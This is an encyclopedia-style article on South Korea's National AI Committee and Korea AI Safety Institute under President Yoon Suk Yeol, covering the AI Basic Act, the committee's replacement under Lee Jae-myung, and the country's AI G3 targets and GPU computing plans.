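# South Korea's National AI Committee and AI Safety Institute under President Yoon Suk Yeol

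## How the two bodies came about

South Korea's government created the National AI Committee and the Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) in 2024, under President Yoon Suk Yeol. Yoon launched the committee, whose official English name was the Presidential Committee on AI, on 26 September and chaired it himself. It brought together ministers and private-sector experts to set AI policy across the whole of government. Korea AISI, which opened on 27 November, is a research unit that studies the risks of AI systems and tests for them.

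The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) ranks between the two bodies. Its minister sat on the committee, under the president, and the institute belongs to a laboratory that the ministry oversees. MSIT handles research, telecommunications and digital policy. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026), a survey of current Korean science policy, the ministry has a 2026 budget of 23.8 trillion won and about a third of all government research money.

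The committee originated in industrial policy and the institute in summit diplomacy, and the two plans developed separately for most of 2024.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2024 | Yoon announces a presidential AI committee at a meeting on the chip industry |
| 25 April 2024 | Ministries set out the AI-Semiconductor Initiative, with the committee due in June |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit; the science minister announces a safety institute |
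| 30 July 2024 | The cabinet approves the committee's founding decree |
| 26 September 2024 | Yoon launches the National AI Committee |
| 27 November 2024 | Korea AISI opens |
| 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 26 December 2024 | The National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act |
| 4 April 2025 | The Constitutional Court removes Yoon from office |
| 3 June 2025 | Lee Jae-myung wins the presidential election |
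| 4 September 2025 | Lee's government replaces the committee |
| 22 January 2026 | The AI Basic Act takes effect |

### The committee and the chip initiative

At the meeting of 9 April 2024, Yoon presented the committee and the AI-Semiconductor Initiative as a package. The initiative was a plan to make Korea one of the world's three leading AI countries (the government's "AI G3") and a leader in the chips that run AI models. *AI-반도체 이니셔티브(안)* (2024), the written plan drafted jointly by the ministries concerned (관계부처 합동), followed sixteen days later. Its short closing chapter on how to organise the work lists the committee first, with a launch date of June.

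The ministries were largely concerned with competition. By their measure, Korean AI technology had risen to 89.1 percent of the American level in 2021 and slipped to 88.9 percent in 2022, and they saw the gap widening again since generative AI arrived. They argued that the next three years would decide who won.

The plan included safety as a research topic, the third of its nine technology projects. The project covered explainable AI, deepfake detection, defences against attacks on models, and "alignment", meaning techniques that let people control and correct what an AI system does. MSIT was to start the work in 2025 and deliver the first explainability and alignment techniques by 2027. The ministries cited a report written for the US State Department on the danger of losing control of very capable AI, but they did not propose an institute to do any testing.

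The cabinet did not approve the decree on the committee's creation and operation until 30 July, after the planned June date, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Steering AI Policy Direction" Establishment of 'National AI Committee'*. The committee replaced a high-level council on AI strategy that MSIT had started in April, so the change was partly a rise in rank from a ministry's council to a presidential one.

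Yoon held the National AI Committee's inauguration and first meeting on 26 September at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where the Go champion Lee Sedol had played the computer program AlphaGo eight years earlier. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), the official account of the day, describes the committee as the central body for national AI policy. AI safety was on the agenda, alongside private investment, infrastructure, talent, and data copyright.

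### The Seoul Summit and the institute

The AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May 2024 was the second in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the first summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the risks of AI. Korea and Britain hosted the Seoul summit together. Heads of government met by video on the first day, and ministers met in person the next day.

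On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on the science of AI safety. *해외 AI안전연구소 추진 현황과 시사점* (유, 노 and colleagues, 2024), a study of foreign safety institutes from Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, reprints both texts in Korean. In the declaration the leaders supported one another's efforts to set up AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies, and promised to build a network among them. In the annex they encouraged public institutions that carry out safety research, test AI systems or write guidance for developers, and listed ways these institutions might cooperate, such as sharing information about what particular models can do and tracking accidents. The wording of both texts is permissive, and no government committed itself to founding a new body.

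After the ministers' session on 22 May, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, told reporters that the government would open a safety institute at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). "We cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society," he said, according to Daum News' *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Fourteen Korean and foreign companies had also signed a pledge at the summit that included acting on feedback from AI safety institutes.

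ETRI is a government-funded electronics and communications engineering laboratory with its headquarters in Daejeon, south of Seoul. It appears twice in the April initiative, once for an international standard on data links between drones and once as a future partner in a shared chip-fabrication service for researchers. Neither project has much to do with AI risk. Hosting the new institute at ETRI placed it under an engineering laboratory, which was itself under MSIT.

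### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a public body that researches the technical risks of advanced AI and tests models for dangerous abilities. It informs ministers and regulators but does not usually license or ban products. The first such institutes were about six months old when Lee Jong-ho made his announcement. 유 and colleagues looked mainly at the British, American and Japanese institutes as they stood in mid-2024.

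Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023, out of a government task force on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but 유 and colleagues compare it to a start-up because its research team reported directly to the minister and the government hired well-known scientists to lead the work. By January 2024 it had about 100 staff, including about 30 technical specialists, and priority access to the leading companies' models and to public supercomputers.

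In its May 2024 tests, for example, the British institute gave five unnamed large language models a set of questions and tasks, and scored whether they complied with harmful requests, answered correctly and finished the tasks. Some models matched doctoral-level experts on chemistry and biology questions. All had trouble with university-level hacking problems, and those that could act as agents managed only short, simple tasks. Most gave harmful answers when testers used basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

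The US government placed its institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, on the basis of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Unlike the British institute, the American one worked mainly on agreeing methods with industry. In February 2024 it formed a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, with working groups on topics such as labelling AI-generated content and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Japan also put its institute inside an existing technical agency. By placing its institute in ETRI, Korea followed the American and Japanese pattern more than the British one.

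When the study came out in September 2024, the institute's host had been chosen, but its role was still undecided. 유 and colleagues proposed dividing the work between the institute and the committee. A top-level policy body, such as the National AI Committee, should develop safety policy that fits both the national strategy and foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. The institute should work on evaluation methods, research facilities, standards and international cooperation. They also gave it a part in policy and legislation, so the two bodies' proposed roles overlapped from the start. They asked for a law that would define the institute's functions and let it bring in people and technology from the private sector.

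Korea AISI opened on 27 November, six months after the minister's announcement. It was set up in Pangyo, a technology district in Gyeonggi Province, rather than at ETRI's headquarters. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) presents the institute as a follow-up to the Seoul Summit.

### The fall of Yoon's government

Six days later, on the night of 3 December 2024, Yoon declared martial law. The National Assembly voted the declaration down within hours and impeached him later that month, which suspended him from office. Acting presidents ran the government until the Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the election of 3 June. Yoon had built the committee around himself as chairman. Lee had promised during the campaign to strengthen it and lead AI policy in person, and on 4 September 2025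 a new decree replaced it with the National AI Strategy Committee, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025). The institute, a lower-level body housed in a laboratory, continued to operate.

### The AI Basic Act

During this crisis, the Assembly passed the law that was meant to give both bodies a legal basis. Legislators had been working on AI legislation since July 2020, when the first bill appeared. A subcommittee merged seven bills in February 2023, and the ministries behind the chip initiative were still counting on that text in April 2024, but a new Assembly convened in June and its members started again with their own bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* counts 20 of these by November; the Ministry of Science and ICT says 19 went into the final text. The responsible committee approved the merged bill on 26 November,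 the day before Korea AISI opened. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, when Yoon was already suspended, and *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, by the law professor Choi, describes the support from both parties as overwhelming. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

The act's full title varies in English because translators render the same Korean word as "basic" or "framework". In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), Article 1 gives the purpose as protecting human rights and dignity and improving the quality of life while strengthening national competitiveness. Both bodies appear in Chapter II, which covers the machinery of government. In the English text bearing the name of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), the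 original headings are "National Artificial Intelligence Committee" for Article 7, "Functions of the Committee" for Article 8 and "AI Safety Institute" for Article 12.

Article 7 of the Act gave a statutory basis to the committee that Yoon had created by decree. The president was to chair it, and Shin & Kim note that a majority of its members had to come from the private sector. The Future of Privacy Forum reads Article 34 as requiring companies that offer "high-impact AI" to meet any further safety requirements the committee sets. The Act uses that term for systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy and loan decisions.

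Article 12 of the AI Basic Act gives the institute a legal basis, as Article 7 did for the committee. MSIT describes its purpose as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from dangers that arise with AI. The institute researches and analyses those risks and works on cooperation, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The ministry handles enforcement. Developers whose systems pass a threshold of training computation must send MSIT the results of their risk assessments. MSIT may also inspect a company it suspects of a breach and order it to stop. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 21,000 US dollars.

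Yoon's committee was replaced before the AI Basic Act could give it a statutory basis. It had existed for almost a year under a presidential decree, which a later president could replace without the Assembly's approval, and Lee did so more than four months before the Act took effect. On 30 December 2025 the Assembly passed an amendment that wrote the committee's new identity into the law (MLex, *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved*, 2025). Article 7 of the amended text, promulgated two days before the Act took effect, is headed "Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy" (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Article 12 still uses the name "AI Safety Institute", and Korea AISI gained a statutory basis when the Act took effect, after nearly fourteen months without one.

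## The National AI Committee: leaders, powers and record

The National AI Committee had 43 members. Yoon chaired it, and the other members were 30 people from outside government, ten ministers or agency heads of ministerial rank, a deputy director of the National Security Office, and the president's senior secretary for science and technology, who acted as the committee's secretary. The founding decree allowed up to 45 members and let the president choose the private members for two-year terms and make one of them vice chair. Yoon chose Yeom Jae-ho, the president of Taejae University, as vice chair.

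The government seats went to the ministers of finance, education, science, foreign affairs, the interior, culture and industry, and to the heads of the communications regulator, the privacy regulator and the digital government committee. The labour minister had no seat, although the committee's tasks included responding to the effects of AI on work. The ministers of health and defence had no seats either.

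Five subcommittees discussed policy in their own fields. Yoon appointed their chairs at the launch, three of them computer scientists.

| Subcommittee | Chair | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and Innovation | Cho Sung-bae | Professor, Yonsei University |
| Industry and Public | Go Jin | Former chair of the digital government committee |
| Talent and Infrastructure | Kim Sun | Professor, Seoul National University |
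| Law and Regulation | Kang Min-goo | Head of the law firm Doul |
| Safety and Trust | Oh Hye-yeon | Professor, KAIST (a state science university) |

### What the committee could decide

Under the decree, the committee was to deliberate on and coordinate AI policy. Asia Business Daily listed six areas: major AI policies, research and investment strategies, infrastructure such as data centres, regulatory reform, the spread of ethical principles for AI, and the response to changes in education, work and the economy.

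Two agenda papers from February 2025 show that a ministry wrote the policy, the committee voted on it, and the ministry carried it out. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, submitted *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (국가인공지능위원회, 2025), a plan for computing power, AI models and talent. The minister for small businesses submitted *AI 스타트업 육성을 통한 AI 활용 확산방안* (국가인공지능위원회, 2025), on AI startups. Each paper opens with a one-sentence motion for the committee to adopt the attached plan.

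The committee's vote to adopt the computing plan did not fund it. On 15 April, eight weeks after the vote, the ministries concerned (관계부처 합동) issued a paper on how they would carry out the plan. They tied the start of the work to a supplementary budget bill the government had just drawn up, which included about 1.8 trillion won for AI. The committee did not gain enforcement powers either, as the privacy regulator kept its own and the AI Basic Act later made MSIT responsible for inspections and fines.

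Some security work was also handled outside the committee, even though a deputy director of the National Security Office was a member. In March 2025, that office set up a separate group on AI security threats, with officials from seven agencies, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025).

The official account of the launch describes the committee as the "central body for establishing national AI policy". This is fair in that ministries brought their plans to it for approval, but too generous if it implies control over whether they carried those plans out. The powers that Lee's government added in September 2025 include checking whether ministries had implemented AI policies and managing their performance. Yoon's committee had no comparable means of making ministries follow through. Shin & Kim describe it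 as having concentrated on advice, which slightly understates its role because it also adopted plans by vote.

### The mandate on risk

None of the six areas was specifically about AI safety. The closest were ethical principles and the response to social change. The list did not mention testing models, tracking accidents or preparing for dangerous capabilities, although the general wording on "major" policies was broad enough to cover them. But safety had its own subcommittee, led by Oh Hye-yeon. A presidential official expected it to focus on deepfakes and fake news, according to *Presidential Office*, The Asia Business Daily's report on the briefing after the first meeting.

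Yoon named much the same problems in his opening speech on 26 September: fake news as a threat to liberal democracy, deepfakes that violate people's rights, and the digital divide, meaning unequal access to technology. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Yoon "Leap to Top 3 AI Powers by 2027"*, the speech was mostly about economic value and competition between countries. Yoon also treated regulation as a possible risk. He wanted to reform copyright and privacy rules so that they kept their core values without hindering innovation.

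Safety came last among the four flagship projects the government announced that day, after computing infrastructure, private investment and the spread of AI through the economy. It shared the fourth project with security and "global leadership". Under that project, the government planned to open the safety institute in November and seek to pass the AI Basic Act by the end of the year.

Neither catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to make biological weapons, nor loss of human control over AI appears in the decree's list of tasks or in the official accounts of the launch and the third meeting. The ministries knew of the concern about loss of control, since they had cited an American report on it in their chip initiative of April 2024. Oh's subcommittee may have discussed either risk, as the public accounts are only summaries. But the committee did not make either a stated priority, and in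 February 2025 it backed a 1 trillion won research programme on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) with no safety item on the agenda.

### The meetings

The first meeting followed the launch ceremony on 26 September 2024. Yeom presented the committee's mission, and Yoo Sang-im presented the direction of a future national AI strategy. Kwak Noh-jung, the head of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix, described the private sector's investment plans, and a vice minister of industry explained how manufacturers and other firms would adopt AI. In the discussion, business leaders asked for help building Korean rivals to the American chip company Nvidia. The culture minister and the head of the privacy regulator promised flexibility on training data. In *South Korea declares 'all-out' effort to be a world AI leader*, a report for the regulatory news service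 MLex, Yoo (2024) summed up the day as putting industry promotion first.

Both safety commitments from that meeting, the institute and the AI Basic Act, were met before the end of the year.

The national AI strategy did not go so well. The Korea Times' *Presidential AI committee to devise nat'l AI strategy early next year* reported that the committee held a workshop on 2 December 2024 to begin drafting it, and that the science ministry promised a finished version in the first quarter of 2025. Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December, a day after the workshop.

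The committee's meeting on 20 February 2025 was officially its third. The second must have taken place in the previous five months, but the published accounts of the first and third meetings do not give its date or describe its business.

Choi Sang-mok, the finance minister and acting president, chaired the third meeting in the committee's conference room in central Seoul. About ten officials and 30 private experts attended, including Yeom. The Chinese company DeepSeek had recently released a model that rivalled American ones, and Choi called this both a crisis and an opportunity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Choi Acting President*. In response, the science ministry expanded a computing infrastructure plan that was due by the end of March. Choi Soo-yeon, the chief executive of the internet company Naver, opened the meeting with a talk on DeepSeek and the Trump administration's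 AI policy, and asked for more public investment in infrastructure.

Venture Square's *National Artificial Intelligence Commission, 3rd National Artificial Intelligence Commission held*, which gives the official account of the day, lists three agenda items: the computing plan, the startup plan and a plan to open up more data for AI. In the third, the privacy regulator proposed letting more industries train AI on unprocessed video and similar data, which until then only developers of self-driving vehicles could use. It also proposed special rules for personal data in AI research. Yoon had asked for this kind of reform in September. Members then discussed models, talent, chips, copyright and privacy rules, and the use of AI in industry and government.

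The committee did not adopt the promised national strategy at this meeting, and apparently never did. The February plans covered many of the same industrial issues, but when the ministries set out their follow-up work in April, they mentioned the computing plan but no wider strategy. Lee's committee produced the first government-wide plan and confirmed it on 25 February 2026, almost a year after the original deadline. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회 and MSIT, 2026) states that its preparation began in September 2025.

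### A presidential committee without its president

A president chairing the committee could, in principle, settle disputes that a science minister could not. But Yoon lost his powers on 14 December 2024, eleven weeks after the committee's launch, when the National Assembly impeached him.

The committee continued to function better than its design suggested it would. It met again within ten weeks, with nearly all its seats filled, and adopted plans from several ministries. It could do this because the ministries drafted the plans and needed the committee mainly for approval. The acting president may even have been a useful chair in one respect, since he also ran the ministry that prepares the budget. But the national strategy, the committee's one large piece of original work, did not appear. The political crisis is an obvious explanation, though the government's rush to respond to DeepSeek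 probably also took time away from the strategy.

The decree of 4 September 2025 that created Lee's committee ended all the private members' two-year terms less than a year after Yoon appointed them. The decree kept the earlier committee's decisions in force and transferred its support staff and budget, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*.

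### The National AI Strategy Committee

Lee kept the basic form of Yoon's committee, with the president as chair, a mix of ministers and private experts, and the goal of making Korea one of the top three AI countries. He enlarged it from 45 seats to 50 and gave it three vice chairs instead of one, including a full-time vice chair from the private sector. The ministers of labour, health, defence, the environment and small businesses gained seats. Werner (2025), in *South Korea Establishes National AI Strategy Committee*, also describes a new council of chief AI officers, made up of deputy ministers and regional officials, to carry out decisions in ministries and local government.

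The new committee can also set the national vision for AI and review ministries' work. It has used this wider role to examine spending, and in March 2026 it published the first combined figures for the government's AI budget, 9.9 trillion won across 741 projects in 41 ministries and agencies, Digital Today reported. The action plan of February 2026 has 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations. The full committee meets less often than Yoon's did, having held three plenary meetings in its first fourteen months, but its subcommittees had met about 300 times by May 2026.

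Observers disagreed about what the change meant for oversight. MLex's *South Korea enacts regulation on reorganized national AI strategy committee* (2025) describes a move away from Yoon's "industry-centered model" towards one that also covers security and governance. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues nearly the opposite. It says that adding the word "strategy" to the committee's name moved the focus from oversight to the economy, and that Korea's AI law favors industry so heavily that its regulatory side is largely symbolic.

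The argument based on the name is weak, because Yoon's committee had done little oversight and had no enforcement powers to lose. The broader complaint has more support, because MSIT's explanation of the new decree did not address the criticism about regulation. The ministry argued for better coordination, presenting the committee as the institutional basis for becoming one of the top three countries in AI.

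The new committee has looked at some social risks. By its first anniversary in September 2026, it had supported a plan to protect jobs during the shift to AI and was preparing another to combat crimes committed with AI, according to Financial News' *Supporting South Korea’s Leap as an Indispensable Global AI Power* (2026). These risks are closer to the harms in Yoon's speech than to loss of control.

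Lee's committee has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In 2026 the full-time vice chair and the president's senior secretary for AI both left to take part in elections, and the government was slow to replace them. In August, 박 (2026) reported in *韓 AI 리더십 공백… G3 동력 꺼져간다* that people in industry and universities saw the long vacancies as a threat to the top-three goal. The government filled both posts by the end of that month. The new full-time vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, had led AI research at Naver before serving as Lee's first AI secretary. He accepted part of the criticism, saying that important issues had piled up during four months without leadership, according to Money Today's *'Second Term of the National AI Strategy Committee' Lee Jae-myung* (2026). The article's machine-translated headline mistakenly gives Ha the president's name.

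Ha now runs the committee day to day and was still in post on 25 November 2026, when he met American companies in Seoul, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*. He chaired its third plenary meeting on 6 November. At that meeting, members adopted a framework for future AI legislation, intended to keep ministries' bills consistent, according to 박 (2026) in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*.

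Ha calls the committee the country's highest "control tower" for AI, but it shares the work with two other offices. According to 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, the president's office coordinates the ministries, the committee handles medium- and long-term strategy, and MSIT carries out policy.

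## The AI G3 goal and the computing and investment plans

In the AI-Semiconductor Initiative of April 2024, the ministries concerned (관계부처 합동) paired the goal of a top-three place in AI ("AI G3") with the goal of first place in low-power AI chips ("low-power AI chip G1"). They expected success in chips to bring Korea to third place in AI as a whole, but did not name an index, score or market share that would show when it had reached that rank.

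In his speech of 26 September 2024, Yoon set 2027 as the deadline for Korea to reach the top three in AI. According to Daum News' *Korea Inc. to invest W65tr in AI in 4 years* (2024), he said that experts regarded six countries as AI powers: the United States, China, Singapore, France, Britain and South Korea. The ministries later described the American and Chinese lead as absolute, so in practice the goal meant finishing ahead of Singapore, France and Britain.

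South Korea's 2019 national AI strategy had already aimed for the country to rank third in digital competitiveness by 2030, according to *National Strategy for AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. MSIT's own council on AI strategy also aimed for the top three when it started work on 4 April 2024, five days before Yoon announced the presidential committee, as Smart City Korea's *Government launches ‘AI Strategy Highest Level Council’* (2024) reported.

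### The April 2024 initiative

The ministries began their argument with AI's use of electricity. Most AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI) paired with memory chips, and data centres full of them use a lot of power. The ministries cited a forecast that the world's data centres could need 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026, roughly what Japan consumes, up from 460 in 2022. Korea led the world in memory chips and came second in contract chipmaking, so the ministries reasoned that it would start from a strong position if the industry had to move to low-power hardware.

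They planned nine technology projects:

- **AI models:** artificial general intelligence, smaller models that need less power, and AI safety.
- **Chips:** memory that does some of the computing itself, Korean AI processors, and new components and packaging.
- **Systems:** data centres built on Korean chips, AI that runs inside phones and cars, and software to replace Nvidia's.

Some technical goals were precise. Engineers were to shrink a large model to a tenth of its size and halve its power use while keeping 98 percent of its performance. Data centres with Korean chips were to run models on a tenth of the energy the best GPU-based centres needed.

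In April 2024 the ministries were seeking 940.5 billion won for that last project over 2025–2031. Ten months later, the computing plan of the National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회) listed it at 403.1 billion won for 2025–2030. By then the government had shifted its attention to buying American GPUs, a different way of reaching the top three from the one in the initiative.

### What would count as third place

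By some measures the ministries cited, Korea was third before Yoon set the goal. They wrote in the initiative that only the United States, China and Korea had a complete AI industry of their own, from chips and cloud services to models and customers. In the February 2025 computing plan, they cited a Stanford count from May 2024 in which Korea tied with Israel for third, with ten foundation models (large general-purpose models) against 133 American and 55 Chinese ones. But they also reported in the initiative that Korea ranked sixth in the 2023 index by the British company Tortoise Media.

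Newer rankings differ just as much. *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권보경, 2026), a study from the steelmaker POSCO's research institute, draws on Stanford's 2026 AI Index and a 2025 technology ranking by Harvard's Belfer Center. In May 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also claimed third place for South Korea in an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyunghoon*.

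| Ranking | What it counts | Korea's place |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, notable models | Notable AI models released in 2025 | 3rd, with 5 (US 50, China 30) |
| Stanford, patents | AI patents per 100,000 people | 1st |
| Stanford, adoption | Share of people using generative AI, late 2025 | 18th |
| Stanford, talent | AI specialists arriving minus those leaving, in 38 OECD countries | 35th |
| Artificial Analysis | Performance of AI models | 3rd, according to Bae |
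| Belfer Center | AI, biotechnology, chips, space and quantum technology combined | 4th |

The count of notable models is the best evidence that Korea has reached its goal, since Canada, France and Britain had one each. But the count is little guide to quality, and Korea can rank third while being far behind the country in second place. Most Korean models have around 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the largest American and Chinese ones have hundreds of billions or more, and 권보경 finds a clear gap in performance. The talent figure is the most awkward for the government, because training and attracting specialists was part of the same campaign.

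### The targets of 2024

The government announced several large figures for the goal. Daum News' *Korean companies pledge to invest 65 trillion won in AI* gives the April 2024 sums and the private investment announced in September. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Administration "Securing 10 AI Unicorns and 200,000 Talents by 2030"* covers MSIT's strategy targets, and the newspaper's report on the presidential briefing explains the plan for financing the computing centre.

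| Commitment | Amount | Payer | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and AI chips | 9.4 trillion won | Government | 2027 | Daum News |
| Fund for AI chipmakers | 1.4 trillion won | Not specified | Not specified | Daum News |
| Private investment in AI | 65 trillion won | Companies | 2024–2027 | Daum News |
| National AI Computing Center | Up to 2 trillion won | Companies and government, with state-bank loans | 2030 at the latest | The Asia Business Daily |
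| Advanced GPUs | Fifteenfold, to over 2 exaflops | Not specified separately | Tied to the centre | The Asia Business Daily |
| AI startups worth over $1 billion ("unicorns") | 10 | Not specified | 2030 | Asia Business Daily |
| AI specialists | 200,000 | Not specified | 2030 | Asia Business Daily |

The government itself pledged the 9.4 trillion won. The companies' figure was seven times as large, and the government was to support that investment with tax breaks and cheaper finance. The initiative's chapter on investment gives neither of the April totals, so it is unclear how much of them was budget spending and how much was loans.

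It is also hard to say whether the government kept the 9.4 trillion won promise. Lee's government replaced it with a plan for about 16 trillion won over five years, as Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide* reported in June 2025. The AI budget for 2026 alone came to 9.9 trillion won, more than Yoon had promised for the whole period to 2027, though the two totals may not cover the same things. The ministries' 2025 papers do not mention the 1.4 trillion won fund, but they do describe a much smaller AI fund of 200 billion won.

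An industry survey estimated the AI workforce at 51,400 in 2023, so Korea would have to almost quadruple it in seven years to meet its target for specialists. 권보경 gives a Bank of Korea figure of about 57,000 for 2024. The two surveys may use different definitions, but neither suggests growth at the required speed.

#### Two exaflops

Park Sang-wook, Yoon's senior secretary for science and technology, announced the target of more than two exaflops at the presidential briefing on 26 September 2024. One exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second, and the briefing equated the target to 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The written account from South Korea's presidential office mentions the computing centre but not its capacity, so the briefing is the official source for the figure. An official gave 2030 as the latest date for completing the centre and expected it to be finished well before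 then.

Two exaflops across 30,000 chips is about 67 trillion calculations per second per chip, which matches Nvidia's rating for the H100 in high-precision arithmetic. AI training mostly uses less precise arithmetic, which the same chip performs roughly fifteen times faster. The same hardware could therefore be rated at 2 exaflops or about 30, so the number of chips is a better measure. A fifteenfold rise to 30,000 implies a starting point of 2,000 H100s, close to the 1,961 that the industry survey found in Korea in 2023.

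#### The 65 trillion won

The private investment averages about 16 trillion won a year over four years, three times the estimated 2023 sales of Korea's entire AI industry (5.2 trillion won). The total probably included chip plants and data centres, especially since the head of SK Hynix presented the companies' plans.

The government did not publish enough to show how much of the investment was new. The four-year period began in January 2024, almost nine months before the announcement, so companies had already spent or committed part of the money. The presidential office did not list the companies or their projects, or estimate what the companies would have invested anyway. Officials at the briefing spoke of a willingness to invest, which is weaker than the "pledge" in the headlines.

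The government does not appear to have published a count since, and any count would depend on which spending qualifies. Samsung Electronics announced in March 2026 that it would invest 110 trillion won in chips that year, according to 권보경. If such spending qualifies, one company could exceed the four-year total in a single year, though investment in AI models and services alone may fall far short of it.

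In early 2025 the National Assembly enacted the promised tax support by adding AI to the list of national strategic technologies, which lets companies deduct 30 to 50 percent of research costs and 15 to 35 percent of investment from their tax.

### The computing plan of February 2025

The plan that the National AI Committee adopted on 20 February 2025 was more concrete than the September targets. In it, the ministries estimated that Korean AI technology was 1.3 years behind America's, compared with 0.9 years for China, 1.0 for Europe and 1.5 for Japan. These figures dated from March 2024, before DeepSeek released its model.

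The ministries blamed much of the gap on hardware. Korea had about 2,000 H100s, while Meta and Microsoft each had about 150,000. The ministries compared two training runs by companies identified only by initials. A foreign company had used about 16,000 H100s to train a 405-billion-parameter model in 54 days. A Korean company had needed 120 days for a model less than a tenth that size because it had 512 chips. DeepSeek said it had used only 2,000 chips of a weaker type. The ministries still concluded that Korea had too few, because a single Chinese company had used about as many chips for one model as Korea had in total.

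They also saw a shortage of AI talent. Korea produced about 2 percent of the world's top fifth of AI researchers, compared with 47 percent for China and 18 percent for the United States.

The government planned first to make more use of GPUs already in the country. It would then add 18,000 by mid-2026, with 10,000 bought during 2025 and 8,000 in a new national supercomputer. In the longer term, the National AI Computing Center would take over, with Korean chips making up half its hardware by 2030.

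The figure of 10,000 came from an example in which ten companies each needed 2,000 H100s for half a year. They could take turns using 10,000 chips, which would cost about 0.8 trillion won. The plan also quotes an unnamed company head who suggested giving 10,000 GPUs to ten companies and predicted ten Korean DeepSeeks by the end of the year.

By 15 April the price of the 10,000 GPUs had almost doubled. In their follow-up paper, the ministries (관계부처 합동) budgeted 1.46 trillion won for them, including servers and the software to run them as one system. Computing took up nearly nine-tenths of the 1.8 trillion won for AI in the supplementary budget bill. The ministries also planned to rent 2,600 GPUs from private companies for 172.3 billion won. Most of these would go to a project in which up to five Korean teams would compete to build a world-class language model.

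Under the follow-up, cloud companies would install the purchased GPUs in their own data centres while a state agency kept ownership, which let the government start before it had a building. The ministries expected to choose a private partner for the computing centre by August, form a joint company by October and open the centre by 2027. They also softened the target for Korean chips from half of the centre's hardware to "up to" half.

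### The GPUs

The government bought more GPUs than it had planned. MSIT spent 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs and divided them among Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), another entry in the OECD database. Asia Business Daily reported in June 2026 that the government had obtained them.

The supercomputer has been slower. The April paper set the start of service for the first half of 2026, with about 8,500 GPUs. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *K-문샷 추진전략* (2026), a strategy for using AI in science, moved the start to the second half. Without the supercomputer, the two projects had delivered about 13,000 of the planned 18,000 GPUs by the middle of the year. Adding the roughly 2,000 H100s from 2023 gives about half of the 30,000 GPUs on which the exaflops target was based. This count leaves out companies' own purchases,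 and newer chips can do more work than an H100.

Lee's government has meanwhile announced larger GPU numbers. In August 2025 Bae aimed for up to 37,000 GPUs by the end of 2026 and said the government would reach its target of 50,000 two to three years early, according to Asia Business Daily's *Minister Baek Kyung Hoon*. In October he spoke of 200,000 within five years, as Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025) reported, and by May 2026 the figure for 2030 was 260,000. These totals apparently include private purchases. By August 2026, the target date for the 50,000 GPUs meant for universities, research institutes and smaller companies was again 2030, as originally planned.

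### The National AI Computing Center

Companies were reluctant to build the centre. MSIT invited bids in January 2025, and the first two rounds failed. The third closed on 21 October with one bidder, a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium to Build "National AI Computing Center" in Haenam*. The ministries had planned to have a joint company in place by then.

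The February plan offered 400 billion won of state capital by 2030 and access to 2.5 trillion won in policy loans, with any loans left over going to other companies' data centres. But the loans had to be repaid, and the private partners would bear much of the risk if demand fell short. 권보경 describes the joint company as 51 percent public, which is hard to reconcile with MSIT's August 2026 description of the centre as having a private-sector structure. The 51 percent figure may reflect earlier terms.

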